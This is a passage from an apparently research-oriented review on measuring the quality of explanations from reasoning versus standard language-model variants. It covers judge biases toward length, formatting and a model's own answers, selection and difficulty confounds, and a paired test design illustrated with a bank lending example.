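The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may also be worse or just different, which can hide a judge's preference for length. Padding isolates length but produces artificial text. Soumik's test seems closer to this comparison, where two variants may give the same reasons at different lengths. The sign of the length effect also differs between judges, so Llama and Claude could reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of explanations.

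The preference for markdown doesn't seem to reflect better readability. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Judges also favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

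D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

If the other judges put an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it puts it third, D is 2. Both rankings are of the same answer, so its quality cancels out. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias persisted when the judges had no scoring guide, and it was only slightly weaker when they knew which model had written each answer.

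A fair measure of a judge's bias toward its own model family compares the support that family's answers get from that judge with the support they get from other judges. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), which tested four model families, Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from a Qwen judge and 54.4% from other judges, while Yi's got 49.7% from a Yi judge and 42.1% from other judges. Both families therefore had the same bias of 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers misleadingly put the bias at 16.0 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, because Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. An older study, *Play Favorites* (2025), also found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges, so it's worth testing the particular judge.

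Family bias matters less when researchers compare two variants of the same model. If a judge gives every GPT-5 explanation the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when researchers subtract one GPT-5 score from another, but it doesn't cancel out in a comparison between GPT-4o and QwQ. Some bias might remain even within a family, because judges seem to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues found that accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. The reasoning variant's phrasing could be more predictable to a judge that is also a reasoning model.

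People can rate explanations more strictly than an automated judge does, and the difference can vary by model. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify the sentiment of WhatsApp messages by young people in Nairobi, who mix English, Swahili and local slang, and to explain each label. Two annotators and GPT-4 rated 480 explanations for faithfulness, cultural fit, logic and clarity. The annotators and GPT-4 ranked the models similarly, but the annotators gave lower scores, especially to open-weight models. If a judge scores weak explanations too high, the gap between good and bad ones looks smaller than it is. Mistral-7B tied for the best labels, but both the annotators and GPT-4 rated its explanations the worst.

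In the same study, whether people or GPT-4 rated more strictly depended on the question, so no single correction would turn GPT-4's ratings into human ones. When both rated messages that GPT-4 had rewritten to reverse their sentiment, people gave lower scores than GPT-4 for naturalness (0.68 against 0.97) but higher scores for preserving the meaning (0.78 against 0.58).

### A better model answers harder questions

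Many scores in this field cover only correct answers, and a reasoning variant usually answers more questions correctly. So even if both variants answer the same 100 questions, the reasoning variant's score will usually cover more answers.

| | Standard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 80 |
| Correct answers with a good explanation | 48 | 60 |
| Share of correct answers with a good explanation | 80% | 75% |

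The reasoning variant explains a smaller share of its correct answers well than the standard variant does, but it gives 12 more answers that are both correct and well explained over the 100 questions. A paper that reports only one of these results could favor either variant, depending on which result it reports.

The reasoning variant's percentage can be lower even if none of its explanations got worse. Both variants may have answered the same 60 easier questions correctly and explained the same 48 well (80%). If the reasoning variant also solved 20 harder questions and explained 12 of those well (60%), its overall rate would be 75%.

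The same totals could also result from a real decline. The reasoning variant might have explained only 42 of the 60 shared questions well and 18 of the 20 new ones, which also makes 60 out of 80. Comparing the variants on the shared questions is the only way to distinguish these cases. This selection effect can't by itself explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 gave worse reasons with thinking turned on in the R-Align tests, because its combined score also fell, and solving extra questions can only raise that score.

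### Harder questions also produce longer traces

Problem difficulty can also distort correlations between trace length and explanation quality, and may have done so in the simulatability tests. In the 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with thinking used about 4,400 tokens per problem on MATH500 and got 93% right. On the harder AIME problems, it used about 11,400 tokens per problem and got 63% right.

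Suppose a model explains 100 easy and 100 hard cases, and longer traces improve its explanations of both kinds. Each cell shows the number of good explanations.

| | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard cases | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All cases | 82 of 100 (82%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

Long traces score higher than short ones on both easy and hard cases, but 15 points lower overall, because most long traces come from hard cases. One would therefore expect a negative correlation between length and quality even if reasoning helped. Sorting questions by difficulty reduces this problem but rarely removes it, since nobody can measure exactly how hard a question is for a given model.

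### A design that would isolate the effect

A convincing test would run the same weights at several levels of reasoning effort, including none. An open-weight model would be best, because the researchers could read the traces and check how much reasoning still appears in the replies at the lowest level. The token limit should be high enough for almost every reply to finish at every level, and the study should report the share that finish.

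Raters would see only the replies, in plain text and at a fixed length. Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, set length ranges, such as 100 to 120 words for one task, and checked how often each model kept to them. The check matters because a model may not follow the instruction. If the main benefit of reasoning is a fuller explanation, a fixed length will hide it, so a second round without the limit would be useful.

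The answer also has to stay constant. The simplest way to ensure this is to compare explanations only for questions where the model gives the same correct answer at every level. Wrong answers need a separate analysis, since a good explanation of a wrong answer exposes the mistake. Researchers could instead supply the answer and ask for reasons, which would keep the hard questions in the test, but the model would then be justifying an answer it was given.

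The raters should be people who could act on the explanation, and they shouldn't know which setting produced it. Nobody should rate two explanations of the same case, because reading the first could influence the rating of the second. A language model could rate a larger sample if it comes from another model family and the researchers check its ratings against the people's. The effort-level runs in the simulatability study met several of these conditions, but used language models as observers.

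Suppose the bank runs this test on 500 old applications. On 400 of them, the model reaches the same correct verdict at every effort level. Credit officers then decide whether each letter gives a sound reason.

| | Sound at high effort | Not sound at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound without reasoning** | 300 | 28 |
| **Not sound without reasoning** | 12 | 60 |

Without reasoning, 328 letters (82%) are sound. At high effort, 312 (78%) are. Only the 40 applications where the two settings differ carry information about the change. If b is the number that improved, c the number that got worse, and n the total, the difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

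(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 12, c = 28 and n = 400, the difference is −4.0 points, and its interval runs from −7.1 to −0.9. If the researchers ignored the pairing and treated the letters as two separate samples, the interval would run from −9.5 to +1.5, and they might report no clear difference.

The bank could then reasonably conclude that high effort makes this model's letters slightly worse when the verdict stays the same. Before attributing this to the reasoning, it should check the low and medium effort levels. A steady decline from none to low, medium and high would support that explanation, while a sudden drop at one level might indicate a problem with formatting or the word limit. The officers should also reread the 28 letters that got worse. If many give a valid reason that the officers hadn't considered, the problem is in the scoring.

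The bank still can't choose a setting from the lower score alone, because the 400 applications exclude every case where effort changed the verdict. Suppose that on the other 100, the model gets 20 right without reasoning and explains 10 of them soundly, while at high effort it gets 60 right and explains 36 soundly. Across all 500, high effort then produces 348 correct verdicts with a sound letter, against 338 without reasoning. High effort would therefore give the bank more correct, well-explained decisions overall, even though its letters on routine cases would be worse. The bank could turn reasoning off for routine applications if it can identify them in advance.
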